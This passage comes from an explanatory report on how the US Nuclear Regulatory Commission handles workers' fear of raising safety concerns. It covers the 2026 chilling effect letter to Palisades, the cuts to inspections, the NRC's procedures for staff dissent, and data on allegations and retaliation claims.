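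If inspectors find signs during routine work that workers are reluctant to raise concerns, they consult their regional managers about a follow-up under Inspection Procedure 93100, a separate inspection of the work environment at one site. The NRC classifies it as a "special and infrequently performed" inspection, and a regional administrator has to approve it, so a plant gets one only after somebody has noticed a problem.

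### From a conversation to a fine

The mildest responses are for inspectors to discuss what they have heard with the plant's managers, or for the agency to warn executives privately, as it may do when a worker expects to lose her job.

If that isn't enough, the NRC can send a chilling effect letter without first finding a violation. The agency names the part of the workforce that is afraid and asks the company to evaluate the problem and plan a remedy. It makes the letter public, so employees, local residents and reporters can see that the NRC thinks people at the plant are afraid to speak. While the letter remains open, it also counts as a warning sign in later inspections.

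But a chilling effect letter is a request based on the NRC's non-binding policy statement and guidance, so the agency can't fine a company merely for giving a poor answer. The letter also doesn't reinstate anyone, remove a manager or stop a reactor. It carries no penalty itself, but if a company ignored it, the agency could respond with more inspections or an order.

A confirmatory order turns commitments the company has agreed to into legal requirements, so it can require measures that the general rules leave voluntary. The NRC can also impose a binding order without the company's agreement.

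A civil penalty is the harshest of these responses, but the NRC needs a violation to impose one, normally retaliation against a particular person. A fine therefore doesn't automatically follow when a letter fails, and a plant might deserve one for what a manager did to a single engineer even if everyone else still speaks freely. Retaliation is also difficult to prove, as the withdrawn case against TVA showed. When a group of workers is afraid to speak, the public letter is often the strongest response the agency has enough evidence to support.

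### Palisades

The NRC sent such a letter in October 2026 to Palisades, a plant on Lake Michigan. The reactor shut down in 2022, and its owner, Holtec International, planned to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. No US company has yet restarted a decommissioned plant.

Palisades had a history of this kind of trouble under its previous owner, Entergy. Twenty-nine of its security officers told the NRC in 2014 that they weren't comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from their supervisors, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades* (2014). The agency thought then that the safety culture had improved in other parts of the plant.

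The number of on-site allegations began to rise as the restart approached. The NRC received 12 in the first nine months of 2026, more than from any other reactor site and over four times the average for the sites on the agency's list. Some of the increase was probably inevitable, because a plant preparing to run again has far more people and work than one waiting for demolition, but inspectors are supposed to look into increases like this.

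The NRC had picked up signs of a problem through its routine inspections and "other avenues". On July 20, 2026, three inspectors, including the manager of the agency's safety culture program, began a follow-up inspection under Procedure 93100. They read records, observed work and interviewed staff, and finished on September 3. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) gives the results. The agency sent it to Holtec with a covering letter on October 13, and the NRC (2026) called the document a chilling effect letter when announcing it.

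The inspectors found no violations, and most people at the plant felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, the NRC found "indications" that employees hesitated to use all the available channels because they feared retaliation. This matters because supply chain staff buy the plant's parts and quality assurance staff check that parts and work meet the required standard, so both may be among the first to know that something is wrong.

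The NRC found that information in the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources had given Holtec's managers a chance to identify the problem. The agency concluded that whatever they had done about it so far had failed, though it did not accuse them of ignoring it. At Palisades, the company received the information but did not manage to fix the problem, which differs from the usual worry that nobody will use an employee concerns program.

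The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an independent organisation with experience in such assessments evaluate the work environment. Within 30 days, Holtec was to send a plan covering:

- what it would do immediately, before the evaluation was complete;
- how the evaluators would be independent of the organisations they were assessing;
- how it would check whether other departments had the same problem;
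- what it would correct and how it would measure the results;
- how it would deal with the effectiveness of its corrective action and employee concerns programs.

The NRC proposed to meet the company about two weeks after receiving the plan.

The letter did not make the restart depend on any of this. The NRC wrote that it remained confident the problem would not adversely affect the restart, because the plant had other protections, such as independent checks of work, supervision and cooperation between departments. It had also found that people across the plant followed procedures and understood that they should stop and ask when unsure. This is reassuring about everyday work but less so about the two departments, because supervision offers little protection if workers are afraid of their supervisors, and quality assurance is itself one of the independent checks.

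The NRC thereby gave up the pressure that had mattered at Millstone, where the owner could not reopen its reactors until it had dealt with the work environment, and left Holtec with less reason to hurry. The choice had some justification. Millstone had years of documented retaliation, whereas the inspectors at Palisades found unhappy workers in two departments and no violation. Holding up the whole plant might also have led colleagues to blame the people who had spoken to the inspectors.

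### The critics and the company's plan

Opponents of the restart thought the NRC had been far too lenient. On August 30, during the inspection, a fuel assembly tipped over as workers were loading the reactor, and the NRC approved Holtec's method for retrieving it the same week it issued the letter. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, called the approval "ironic" in The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). He said that nine of 15 reactor operators had recently failed an exam, and that more than half the people in the two departments thought management would fire them for raising concerns.

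The NRC's covering letter was more cautious, giving no proportion and mentioning retaliation in general rather than dismissal. The agency told The National that the problem was limited to the two departments and that it would continue to verify that Palisades met safety requirements. The National's *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (2026) reports that Gundersen also wrote to Senator Edward Markey, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, complaining that the agency had ignored or rebuffed him for three years. Gundersen's colleague Kevin Kamps warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. The findings about the work environment don't support a prediction that dramatic, although a plant with frightened quality inspectors is more likely to miss a defective part.

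Holtec recovered the fuel assembly on October 21 and has since finished loading the reactor. It has also sent the NRC its plan. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* reported that the company was "required" to do so, though the NRC used the word "requests". Holtec has held town hall meetings in the two departments, put up posters and sent video and audio messages from senior staff. An assessment team will interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February.

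The plan includes some sensible protections for the interviews. Plant staff may help with scheduling and records, but they can't choose who is interviewed, sit in on confidential interviews or change the team's findings. The NRC had asked for an independent organisation, but the plan promises less. According to Michigan Public, it says evaluators will be independent "of the affected departments and of decisions under review", which would allow Holtec to use its own people from elsewhere in the company.

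The posters and messages are unlikely to achieve much alone. People in these departments presumably know that the company has a policy against retaliation, and they will care more about what happens to the next colleague who objects to something. The timetable is also tight. Holtec no longer gives a restart date, but a contract commits it to selling power by March 1, 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). If it meets that date, the team will be following up on its recommendations in the last weeks before the plant starts producing electricity, when schedule pressure is likely to be worst.

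### Fewer routine checks

While the NRC was finding that workers at Palisades were afraid to speak, it was also cutting the routine inspections that can reveal such fear. On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved a large reduction in baseline inspections, the standard set that every operating plant receives under the Reactor Oversight Process. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC's public summary of the decision, puts the total cut in inspection hours at 38%. That figure includes proposed changes to security inspections and changes made in 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of an average number.

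The NRC staff's proposal, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), would have cut annual inspection time at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours to 1,245. The Commission then moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years and kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to abolish. Together, these amendments cut roughly another 80 hours a year.

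The team inspection matters most for work environments. Every two years, a team of four used to examine how each plant identified and resolved problems. The NRC staff wanted to give this work to the resident inspectors, with a special team available if concerns arose. The Commission kept the team because it considered a plant's ability to resolve problems important to every area of safety, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing its reform push, NRC approves significant revisions to reactor oversight process* (2026) explains. But under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the team now has two members, visits every three years and examines only the corrective action program.

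The NRC therefore reduced its reviews of the work environment. Obadina and Siwy's presentation on the new procedure, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, summarised the change in the team's scope as "Four areas → One area". Reviews of obstacles to the free flow of information, the plant's own audits, and its use of lessons from other plants are now optional annual checks. Inspectors must follow up at least seven selected issues a year, and they "may" make the work environment one of them. One of the procedure's objectives is still to confirm that plants have a safety-conscious work environment, but it no longer requires inspectors to take any step to do so.

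The cuts continued after the vote. Obadina and Siwy gave the new team inspection 105 to 121 hours per site. In the September version of the procedure, the NRC reduced this to between 64 and 81 hours so the inspection would fit into one week.

The NRC justifies all this by arguing that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has barely changed. Events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, but baseline inspection hours had dropped by only about 7%. Congress, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and the White House, in Executive Order 14300, had also told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

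The staff based its argument about the biennial team inspection on ten years of findings. Inspectors had made 972 findings under the problem-resolution procedure, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were rated white, the first level above green, and the team had found none of those. The staff concluded that resident inspectors were more likely to catch significant problems in their daily work than the team was.

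This is a reasonable way to judge a search for faulty equipment, but it barely measures how well an inspection detects workers' fear of speaking up. The inspection at Palisades uncovered two chilled departments and no violations, so it would score zero on a count of significant findings. The NRC staff acknowledged that inspections can be valuable without findings, but gave particular attention to procedures that consistently produced few or none. The safety record has a similar limitation, as Davis-Besse's good ratings showed.

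In listing the plan's drawbacks, the staff themselves warned that fewer inspections could mean early signs of declining safety at a plant are found later, that smaller teams might miss hidden faults, and that giving inspectors more choice could lead to different standards at different sites. One NRC employee or group formally objected to another part of the package, which raised the threshold for recording minor faults. Under the new threshold, inspectors generally record a fault only if it has had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action.

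That threshold also affects how inspectors detect fear among workers. When they record a fault, they can note that a poor work environment contributed to it, and their instructions list such a finding as a warning sign. If they record fewer faults, they will have fewer chances to notice the connection, and the staff conceded that the change might affect how the agency assesses such underlying causes.

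Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued for work environment inspections before the Commission voted. He told WLRN in comments about St. Lucie that the NRC began them because it recognised how important a good safety culture was, and that a toxic environment could contribute to a more serious event.

Each operating plant still has two resident NRC inspectors, who see the plant's staff every day. But these inspectors are also taking over work from the regional offices. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although this was better than in previous years.

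The agency can also point to Palisades, where the reduced program did not prevent the NRC from finding the problem. The follow-up inspection there began in July, more than two months after the narrower procedure first took effect. But Palisades was a relatively easy case, because its restart was closely watched and a rising number of people were contacting the regulator. An optional review is more likely to miss a plant where workers are too afraid to contact the regulator, because nothing would prompt an inspector to conduct one. The staff plan to assess the effects of the changes by December 2028. The Commission has said the staff may adjust the inspections again if they see a significant decline in safety performance, but by then workers may have been keeping quiet for some time.

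## How does the regulator treat disagreement among its own staff?

Like plant workers, NRC engineers and inspectors sometimes think their managers are making a dangerous mistake. For example, some NRC staff had concerns about letting Davis-Besse keep running into 2002. Employees can pursue such a disagreement through the open door policy, a non-concurrence or a differing professional opinion, depending largely on whether the agency has already settled its position.

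The open door policy is the broadest of these. Any NRC employee can discuss any work-related concern with any supervisor or manager in the agency. Under the NRC directive on the policy, managers should try to resolve the concern and tell employees about the more formal procedures.

A non-concurrence is a formal objection to a document the staff are still reviewing. One example is the 2026 objection to recording fewer minor inspection faults. The NRC staff reported it to the commissioners before the commissioners approved the change.

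A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted in a signed document. An employee whose non-concurrence fails can raise the same objection as a differing professional opinion once the document is issued. The NRC (2023) set out the procedure in Management Directive 10.159, which it revised in July 2023 and again in March 2026. The 2023 edition describes the full process before the agency cut its time limits.

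### Filing an opinion

Suppose an NRC engineer named Luis learns that his office has let a plant put off inspecting some welds until its next refuelling shutdown. He thinks the office underestimated how fast cracks can grow.

The NRC expects an employee who disagrees with a decision to talk first to their supervisor or to the managers responsible for it. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record of them. The employee can skip them only if something prevented them, and must explain what it was.

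Almost anyone who works for the NRC can file an opinion, including supervisors and contractors. The exceptions are the commissioners and some employees in confidential or policy-making posts. Agency lawyers also can't file one about a case in which they represent the NRC. If a contract doesn't have enough money left to pay for preparing an opinion, the contractor can ask the NRC for more.

A differing professional opinion (DPO) must relate to the agency's mission, which covers more than reactor safety. NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*, for example, concerns recordkeeping in a regional office. The procedure excludes complaints about misconduct or retaliation, which usually go to the inspector general. It also excludes matters the commissioners are reviewing and repeats of earlier opinions that add no significant new information.

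Luis fills in a form. He identifies the decision he disagrees with, explains his view, describes what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt it, and proposes alternatives. He rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. He can also list colleagues he would like on the review panel, in order of preference. He may do this during working hours, but he has to agree on how long he spends on it with his immediate supervisor, who may well have supported the decision.

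If Luis does not want to be named, a manager or the head of the program can file on his behalf and relay messages. The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions, although it may refer one to its investigators, its inspector general or the program that handles allegations. Luis has fewer ways to conceal his identity than Dana, the weld inspector, who could have made her allegation to the NRC anonymously.

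### From screening to decision

The 2023 edition gave the agency 135 business days, about six months, to answer an opinion. The goals for the individual steps add up to that total.

| Step | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the opinion | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Set up a panel | 10 |
| Panel reviews the issue and reports | 75 |
| Senior manager decides | 30 |

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the form. They can consult a "Tiger Team", a pool of the agency's experts, about whether the issue is new and how much it matters for safety. The program manager usually arranges a meeting between the employee and the manager who will make the decision. If the two agree on a solution, the employee can withdraw the opinion and the case closes, which the NRC calls "rapid resolution."

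If Luis and the manager don't agree, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. If Luis provided a list of candidates, one member should come from it. The chair must be a senior manager or adviser, normally from outside the office that will decide the case, and can't be Luis's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The other members can't have authority over him either. The panel should also exclude, "to the extent possible", anyone who worked on the decision he is challenging. This may be difficult in a narrow specialty, where the only people who know enough to judge the question may have worked on the original decision.

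The panel meets Luis and writes a short summary of the issues for him to correct. If he doesn't reply within 10 business days, the panel can go ahead without him. The summary limits the review, so if Luis later realises that the same mistake affected another plant, the panel can add that plant to the case only if the decision-maker and the director of the Office of Enforcement approve.

Panel members can read records, interview colleagues and bring in experts from elsewhere, such as the national laboratories. They should ignore Luis's qualifications and his possible motives for filing. This rule is useful because the easiest way to dismiss an awkward colleague is to question their competence or motives.

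The panel only makes recommendations. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, or a regional administrator does if the document came from a region. Either can delegate the decision to a deputy. The decision-maker must explain the reasons in writing but can reject all of the panel's recommendations. Employee concerns programs at nuclear plants have the same weakness.

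One argument for this arrangement is that the director is responsible for the office's work and has the authority to correct it, while a panel that could overrule directors would be making safety decisions without being accountable for the results. But the director could still reject Luis's position even if he persuaded all three members of the panel.

### The appeal

Luis then has 15 business days to appeal. Appeals go to the executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the disputed decision came from an office that reports to them. The original decision-maker writes a response to Luis's objections. Whoever hears the appeal can review the case as they see fit and doesn't have to form a second panel. The NRC aims to answer within 77 business days of the appeal, and that answer is final.

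An opinion that goes through every step could therefore take 227 business days, or more than ten months, without anyone missing a deadline.

Only current employees can appeal, which excludes contractors and anyone who leaves the agency while waiting for the first decision. Luis must carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if he still thinks it is wrong.

### Who gets to read it

When a case closes, the program manager asks the employee whether the NRC should consider publishing the file. Management then decides what to release. The employee can ask the NRC to remove their name from the public version. Anyone can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act, even if the employee did not want it published.

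An opinion can also reach people with influence over the decision. If the opinion concerns a document going to the commissioners, the staff must attach the case file. If the opinion is public and concerns a document on which the NRC is seeking comments, the official notice must refer to it. A member of the public challenging a proposed rule could then cite an NRC engineer who also opposed it.

It is hard to tell from the published files how often dissenting employees succeed. The 2023 edition calls for periodic assessments of the program but not for a public count of outcomes. The published files leave out cases where the employee wanted privacy, cases that managers decided to withhold, and cases that employees withdrew. Withdrawn cases include those settled through rapid resolution, where the employee may have got what they wanted. Counting only published decisions could therefore underestimate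 how often dissent leads the agency to change its position.

### Protection from retaliation

Neither managers nor colleagues may retaliate against anyone who takes part, including panel members. Managers must check that a proposed personnel action is not a punishment for using the program, and using it must not count against anyone in a performance appraisal. As at nuclear plants, a supervisor can still discipline an employee for unrelated reasons.

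An NRC employee who has suffered retaliation can file a grievance, use an internal procedure run by the NRC's personnel office, or complain to the inspector general or the US Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency. The NRC also mentions a whistleblower complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act, the statute that protects workers at nuclear plants.

The NRC applies the concept of a chilling effect to its own managers as well as to licensees. It defines a chilling effect among its staff as a reasonable perception that managers suppress, discourage or punish differing views, and managers must act when employees report one. But no outside regulator inspects the NRC's work environment or sends it a public letter when its staff are afraid to speak up. The inspector general comes closest to that role, investigating alleged retaliation and surveying the staff about safety culture.

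The inspector general's work has also led the NRC to change the procedure. The inspector general's office audited it in September 2000, and the NRC (2004) rewrote the directive to adopt changes recommended in the audit and by a later review panel. The NRC issued the 2023 edition partly in response to the inspector general's surveys and a 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects at the agency. The NRC evidently took possible fear among its staff seriously enough to study it, though it was still revising the rules more than two decades after the audit.

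### Two disputes where time mattered

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of the Unit 3 reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. These generators power safety equipment if the plant loses its normal electricity supply. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service, but the repair needed far longer. The owner asked the NRC to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62. The NRC approved both requests, and one or more of its staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals.

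Lochbaum subtitled his article for the Union of Concerned Scientists "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong." The subtitle suggests that the dissent drew some agreement on the details but did not change the result, though Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, was not a neutral judge.

The longest extension was for 62 days. Under the edition of the directive then in force, the NRC (2015) aimed to answer an opinion within 120 days, so it could have met its deadline and still replied long after the extra risk was over. Even a dissenter who was right would have won only an apology or a better policy for next time, without changing how long the reactor ran with one generator.

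The second dispute moved slowly even by those standards. On October 6, 2008, an NRC employee filed a nine-page opinion about how the agency planned to close Generic Safety Issue 191, a long-running question about whether debris could block emergency cooling after a pipe broke. The case was at the appeal stage by mid-2009, according to the index of records in NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010). In April 2010, in response to a Freedom of Information request, the agency released the opinion and emails about how it was handled, which are listed in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010).

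Nine months is a long time to wait if the employee is right and reactors are running with the fault, though it is not absurd for a hard technical question that the industry and the NRC had already argued about for years.

### The 2026 revision

The NRC's official goal for answering a differing professional opinion grew from 120 days in 2015 to 135 business days in 2023. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency cut that goal to 11 to 21 business days in March 2026. It also now aims to finish non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 business days, in 11 to 15.

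Mike King, the regulator's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" at resolving these disputes and that many were "not all that safety significant." Employees start about ten or fewer disputes a year, out of thousands of agency decisions.

The NRC is relying on several changes to save time. A new screening tool ranks each dispute by its importance for safety, and the more important ones get more resources. Staff check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. People assigned to a case now work only on that case until they finish, whereas they used to fit it around their normal jobs.

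The check for earlier disputes is only partly new, since the 2023 edition already excluded repeats and had the Tiger Team look for them. The exclusive assignments are probably the most valuable change. A panel member who spent a quarter of each day on a case for 75 business days would have given it about 19 full days. A member working on it full-time could do nearly as much work within a month.

However, extra effort can't shorten some of the old steps. Luis had up to 10 business days to comment on the panel's summary of his concerns, which alone would use almost all of an 11-day target. A panel that needed help from a national laboratory, or wanted to consult the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, would have to wait until those people were available. If the agency holds to the new targets, panels will have to cut back on these steps or the agency will have to find a simpler form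 of review.

The NRC tested the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days, about 87% faster than before. This is encouraging for non-concurrences, but there were only two cases, and they may have been easy ones. It is weaker evidence about differing professional opinions, because the earlier process for those was much longer.

### Is faster better?

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make sure that the effect of staff disputes on decisions and schedules was "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion." This gave the agency a reason to speed up, and Executive Order 14300 added general pressure for efficiency.

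In June 2025, before the revision, a group that included former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff met for a workshop on the agency's culture. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) lists improvements to the differing professional opinion and concurrence processes among the subjects of the workshop's four sessions.

The benefits of a quick review depend on which procedure the employee uses. A non-concurrence concerns a decision the agency hasn't made yet, so a slow one can hold up a licence or a rule, and an applicant may lose months over a point that turns out to be trivial. A differing professional opinion concerns a decision the agency has already made. Filing one does not automatically suspend that decision, though senior managers should act if the issue seems to pose an immediate danger. When the NRC takes six months over an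 opinion, the plant usually keeps running on the terms the dissenter objects to. Dissenters and the public therefore have at least as much to gain from a quick answer as the industry does, as long as the review is still good enough to find a real mistake.

The new targets are harder to defend as proportionate, because a proportionate system would settle minor disputes quickly and give serious ones the time they need. The NRC has cut its longest target for an opinion from 135 business days to 21, so even the most serious dispute is supposed to end in about four weeks. In 2023 the NRC warned against a "schedule-driven process" and said that a case might need more or less than the standard time, depending on its importance and complexity. King says the revision will not make reviews less thorough. The agency could support that claim by readily exceeding the targets when a case is difficult.

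The screening tool raises another problem. It ranks issues by how dangerous they are, which is often what the dissenter and the agency disagree about. Luis objects to delaying the weld inspections because he thinks the delay is more dangerous than his managers believe. If the people who apply the tool start from the managers' estimate, they may give his case too little attention to discover that the estimate was wrong. A ranking based on the NRC's view of the leak at Davis-Besse, for instance, would have been low. It would help if someone outside the responsible office did the ranking and the employee could challenge it.

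The agency also has fewer people to do this work. At a hearing on the fiscal 2027 budget, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts, and Crowell expected "interns and fellows" to replace them. Experienced staff are the most likely to spot a flaw in a technical decision, and the agency also needs them to sit on panels. The fewer there are, the harder it is to take one off other work for a month. The budget proposal would also cut funding by 24.2% for the inspector general, whose office handles complaints from employees who suffer retaliation for dissent.

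In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the Trump administration of increasingly interfering with the agency's ability to set safety standards independently. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh told the agency's annual conference in March 2026 that it remained an independent regulator committed to safety, but he also defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning the start of construction on projects it had licensed.

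Nieh's definition doesn't show that anyone has punished or ignored a dissenter. But an engineer who objects to a licence will know that she is delaying what the chairman wants to count. Formal protection from retaliation does little to relieve that pressure, because she can feel it without anyone threatening her.

On September 18, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh about the changes the agency was making under Executive Order 14300. They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, including the reorganisation and the cuts to inspection, along with management's response to each. They wanted an answer within 15 days.

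Their request would get around the usual restrictions on publication because it covers disputes that the employee or management might have preferred to keep private. It would also help show whether NRC staff are still willing to object, and how their managers respond, while the agency is rewriting most of its rules. A short list would be ambiguous, as low allegation counts are at nuclear plants, because staff might agree with the changes or might think objecting is pointless. The agency's responses would be more informative, especially for cases it finished in two or three weeks, because readers could check whether it had answered the objection.

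Disclosure also has a drawback, because an engineer who expects a congressional committee to read her objection may write it more cautiously or not at all. The NRC could reduce that risk by removing names, though colleagues might still guess who wrote the objection.

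## How well do these programs work?

Millstone and Davis-Besse show what can go wrong at one plant, but not how well the channels work across the industry. The national figures that might show this are incomplete. Workers raise most concerns with their managers, who settle them internally, so allegations to the NRC cover only a minority of concerns. NRC staff noted that they had no similar figures for the concerns that employee concerns programs received and resolved (NRC, 1997).

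### Allegations to the NRC

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other nuclear facilities and their suppliers in 2024, and 268 in 2023, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The yearly total had been falling since 2015, but it began to rise in 2021 and changed little between 2023 and 2024.

The national total includes concerns from workers, complaints from the public, suspicions raised by NRC staff, and companies' own reports of possible wrongdoing by their employees. Companies submitted 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more workers are speaking up.

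The number of allegations at individual sites varies widely from year to year. St. Lucie had 4 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025, and the NRC figures for some other sites change just as abruptly.

| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, new units (Georgia) | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| South Texas Project | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Columbia (Washington) | 11 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
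| River Bend (Louisiana) | 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Quad Cities (Illinois) | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Millstone (Connecticut) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A few of these allegations probably came from the public. The NRC labels them as coming from workers and anonymous sources, but the figures for past years match an NRC table that covers every source outside the agency.

Allegations at Vogtle fell as two new reactors moved from construction into operation, in August 2022 and July 2023. Big engineering projects employ more people and usually produce more allegations, so the drop is weak evidence of whether workers there felt safer speaking up.

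### Reading a high or low number

Few allegations can mean safety, fear or good internal channels, and many can mean trouble or trust in the NRC.

The NRC makes a rough adjustment for size. It looks more closely at a site if allegations from workers and anonymous sources exceed a set multiple of the median for operating sites: 2.25 times for a site with one reactor, 3 times for two reactors, and 4.5 times for three. The median in 2024 was three, so the thresholds were 7, 10 and 14 allegations.

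Only St. Lucie and Quad Cities crossed them. Inspectors confirmed that St. Lucie's operators were afraid to speak up, but at Quad Cities they spoke to 179 people and found an adequate environment for raising concerns. The NRC had already carried out its special work environment inspection at Quad Cities in August 2023, a year in which the site had only three allegations. Allegation counts are useful for deciding where to inspect, but not for predicting what inspectors will find.

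The findings also depend on whom inspectors interview. In June 2024, a team interviewed 12 people from four departments at St. Lucie and concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns, although most of the 12 were hesitant to take them to the employee concerns program. The NRC found a fear of raising concerns only through a separate, much larger set of interviews in the operations department.

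The most useful missing figure is the number of concerns that each company's program receives, broken down by department and subject. If allegations to the NRC fell while internal concerns rose, workers would probably be gaining trust in the company. If both fell, the plant might have fewer problems or workers might be reporting fewer of them, and a confidential survey could help tell which. It would also help to know how often inspectors find faults that workers must have noticed but never reported.

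St. Lucie shows how such a comparison could work. The NRC received six retaliation concerns about the plant in 2024, but the company's program received none. Workers evidently didn't want to take that kind of complaint to the company.

### How many concerns the NRC confirms

From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about companies that handle nuclear materials. Part of the gap may come from what people report. Materials cases include reports from consumers who find radioactive products for sale online, which are easier to check than a worker's account of what happened inside a plant. Some of the unsubstantiated concerns may have been true, since the NRC also closes cases when it lacks the information to decide.

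Even when the NRC substantiates a concern, it rarely takes action against the company. Between January 2020 and November 2024, it substantiated at least one concern in each of 30 allegations about the new Vogtle reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists only three allegations about those reactors that led to a violation, an inspection finding, an order or a similar step. Across all operating reactors, about 30 allegations led to such a step in almost five years.

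This can have innocent explanations. A concern can be accurate without describing a broken rule, and a company may fix the fault before the NRC needs to act. But a worker who risked her job to report a concern may be disappointed to learn that she was right and the regulator did nothing further.

### Retaliation claims at the NRC

Retaliation was the largest category of reactor concerns in 2024, unless falsified records and counterfeit parts are grouped with other wrongdoing. The NRC ranks the categories but does not give their percentages.

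Most retaliation claims end early. The NRC will offer mediation or investigate only if a claim includes enough facts to suggest that retaliation occurred. Only 41% of claims about reactors passed this test in 2024, and 39% did in 2023. The site figures in NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* add up to 88 claims that passed at operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026, or about 20 a year.

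By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concerns from 2024. That could still change, because most of the claims that warranted investigation were still open. In fiscal 2024, the agency's investigators took up to 12 months to reach their findings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Office of Investigations FY 2024 Annual Report Shows Whistleblower Allegations* (2025).

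The NRC had closed 26% of the claims that passed the initial test. In 83% of those cases, the worker had turned down mediation or an investigation and withdrawn the complaint. Some may have found another job or reached a private agreement, and others may have decided the process wasn't worth the exposure. Their reasons are worth knowing because their claims had already passed the NRC's initial test.

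Mediation has not resolved many recent cases. The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and eight of those offers led to mediation. By mid-April 2025, only one case mediated in 2024 had settled. In the past, about half of mediated cases settled.

The number of proven retaliation cases is also a poor measure of how afraid workers are to speak up. The NRC closed all six 2024 retaliation concerns from St. Lucie without substantiating any, and a third of the workers involved had chosen not to pursue theirs. Yet it confirmed that operations staff there were afraid to speak up. The NRC sent no company a chilling effect letter that year.

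### Delays at the Labor Department

Speed matters to a worker who has lost her job and wants the Labor Department to reinstate her, but the fullest figures on how long cases take are old. They come from GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), which drew on records of cases that the department closed at each of its three stages between October 1993 and June 1996. GAO's auditors also interviewed ten workers who had filed complaints, eight lawyers, and officials from three companies and the industry's policy organisation.

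| Stage | Cases | Average time | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 164 | 128 days | 22 |
| Judge's recommended decision | 118 | 271 days | 49 |
| Secretary of Labor's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 | 74 |

The department met its 30-day limit for investigations in 16% of cases. Adding the average times for each stage, using the 1996 figure for the last, gives about two and a half years for a case that went through every stage, compared with the 90 days the law allowed. This is a rough estimate, because the department kept separate databases that neither it nor GAO could easily match, so nobody knew how long whole cases took.

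The number of successful claims is also hard to determine because many ended in settlements, which could range from full compensation to a small payment to a worker who had run out of money. The NRC had no systematic record of how often each company settled.

The delays also protected some employers from penalties. The NRC has five years to impose a fine for a violation. At the time, it usually waited for the Labor Department to finish, and in some cases the five years ran out. GAO also found that NRC files were missing 22 of the 217 final decisions, including one that had found retaliation.

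By the time GAO reported, the department had cleared its backlog, and an official said the last stage took about four months on average. Workers can also now go to federal court after waiting a year, so a slow case need not hold them up as long as it could in the 1990s.

### What the auditors recommended

GAO was following up on several earlier reviews. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in May 1993 that the office preparing the Secretary's decisions was a "burial ground" for cases. The 26 oldest cases had waited there for an average of 7.5 years.

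In July of the same year, the NRC's inspector general reported that workers who had raised concerns believed the agency did little to protect them or to investigate retaliation promptly. In December he found that the NRC mainly reacted to complaints and had no program for assessing a plant's work environment before something serious happened.

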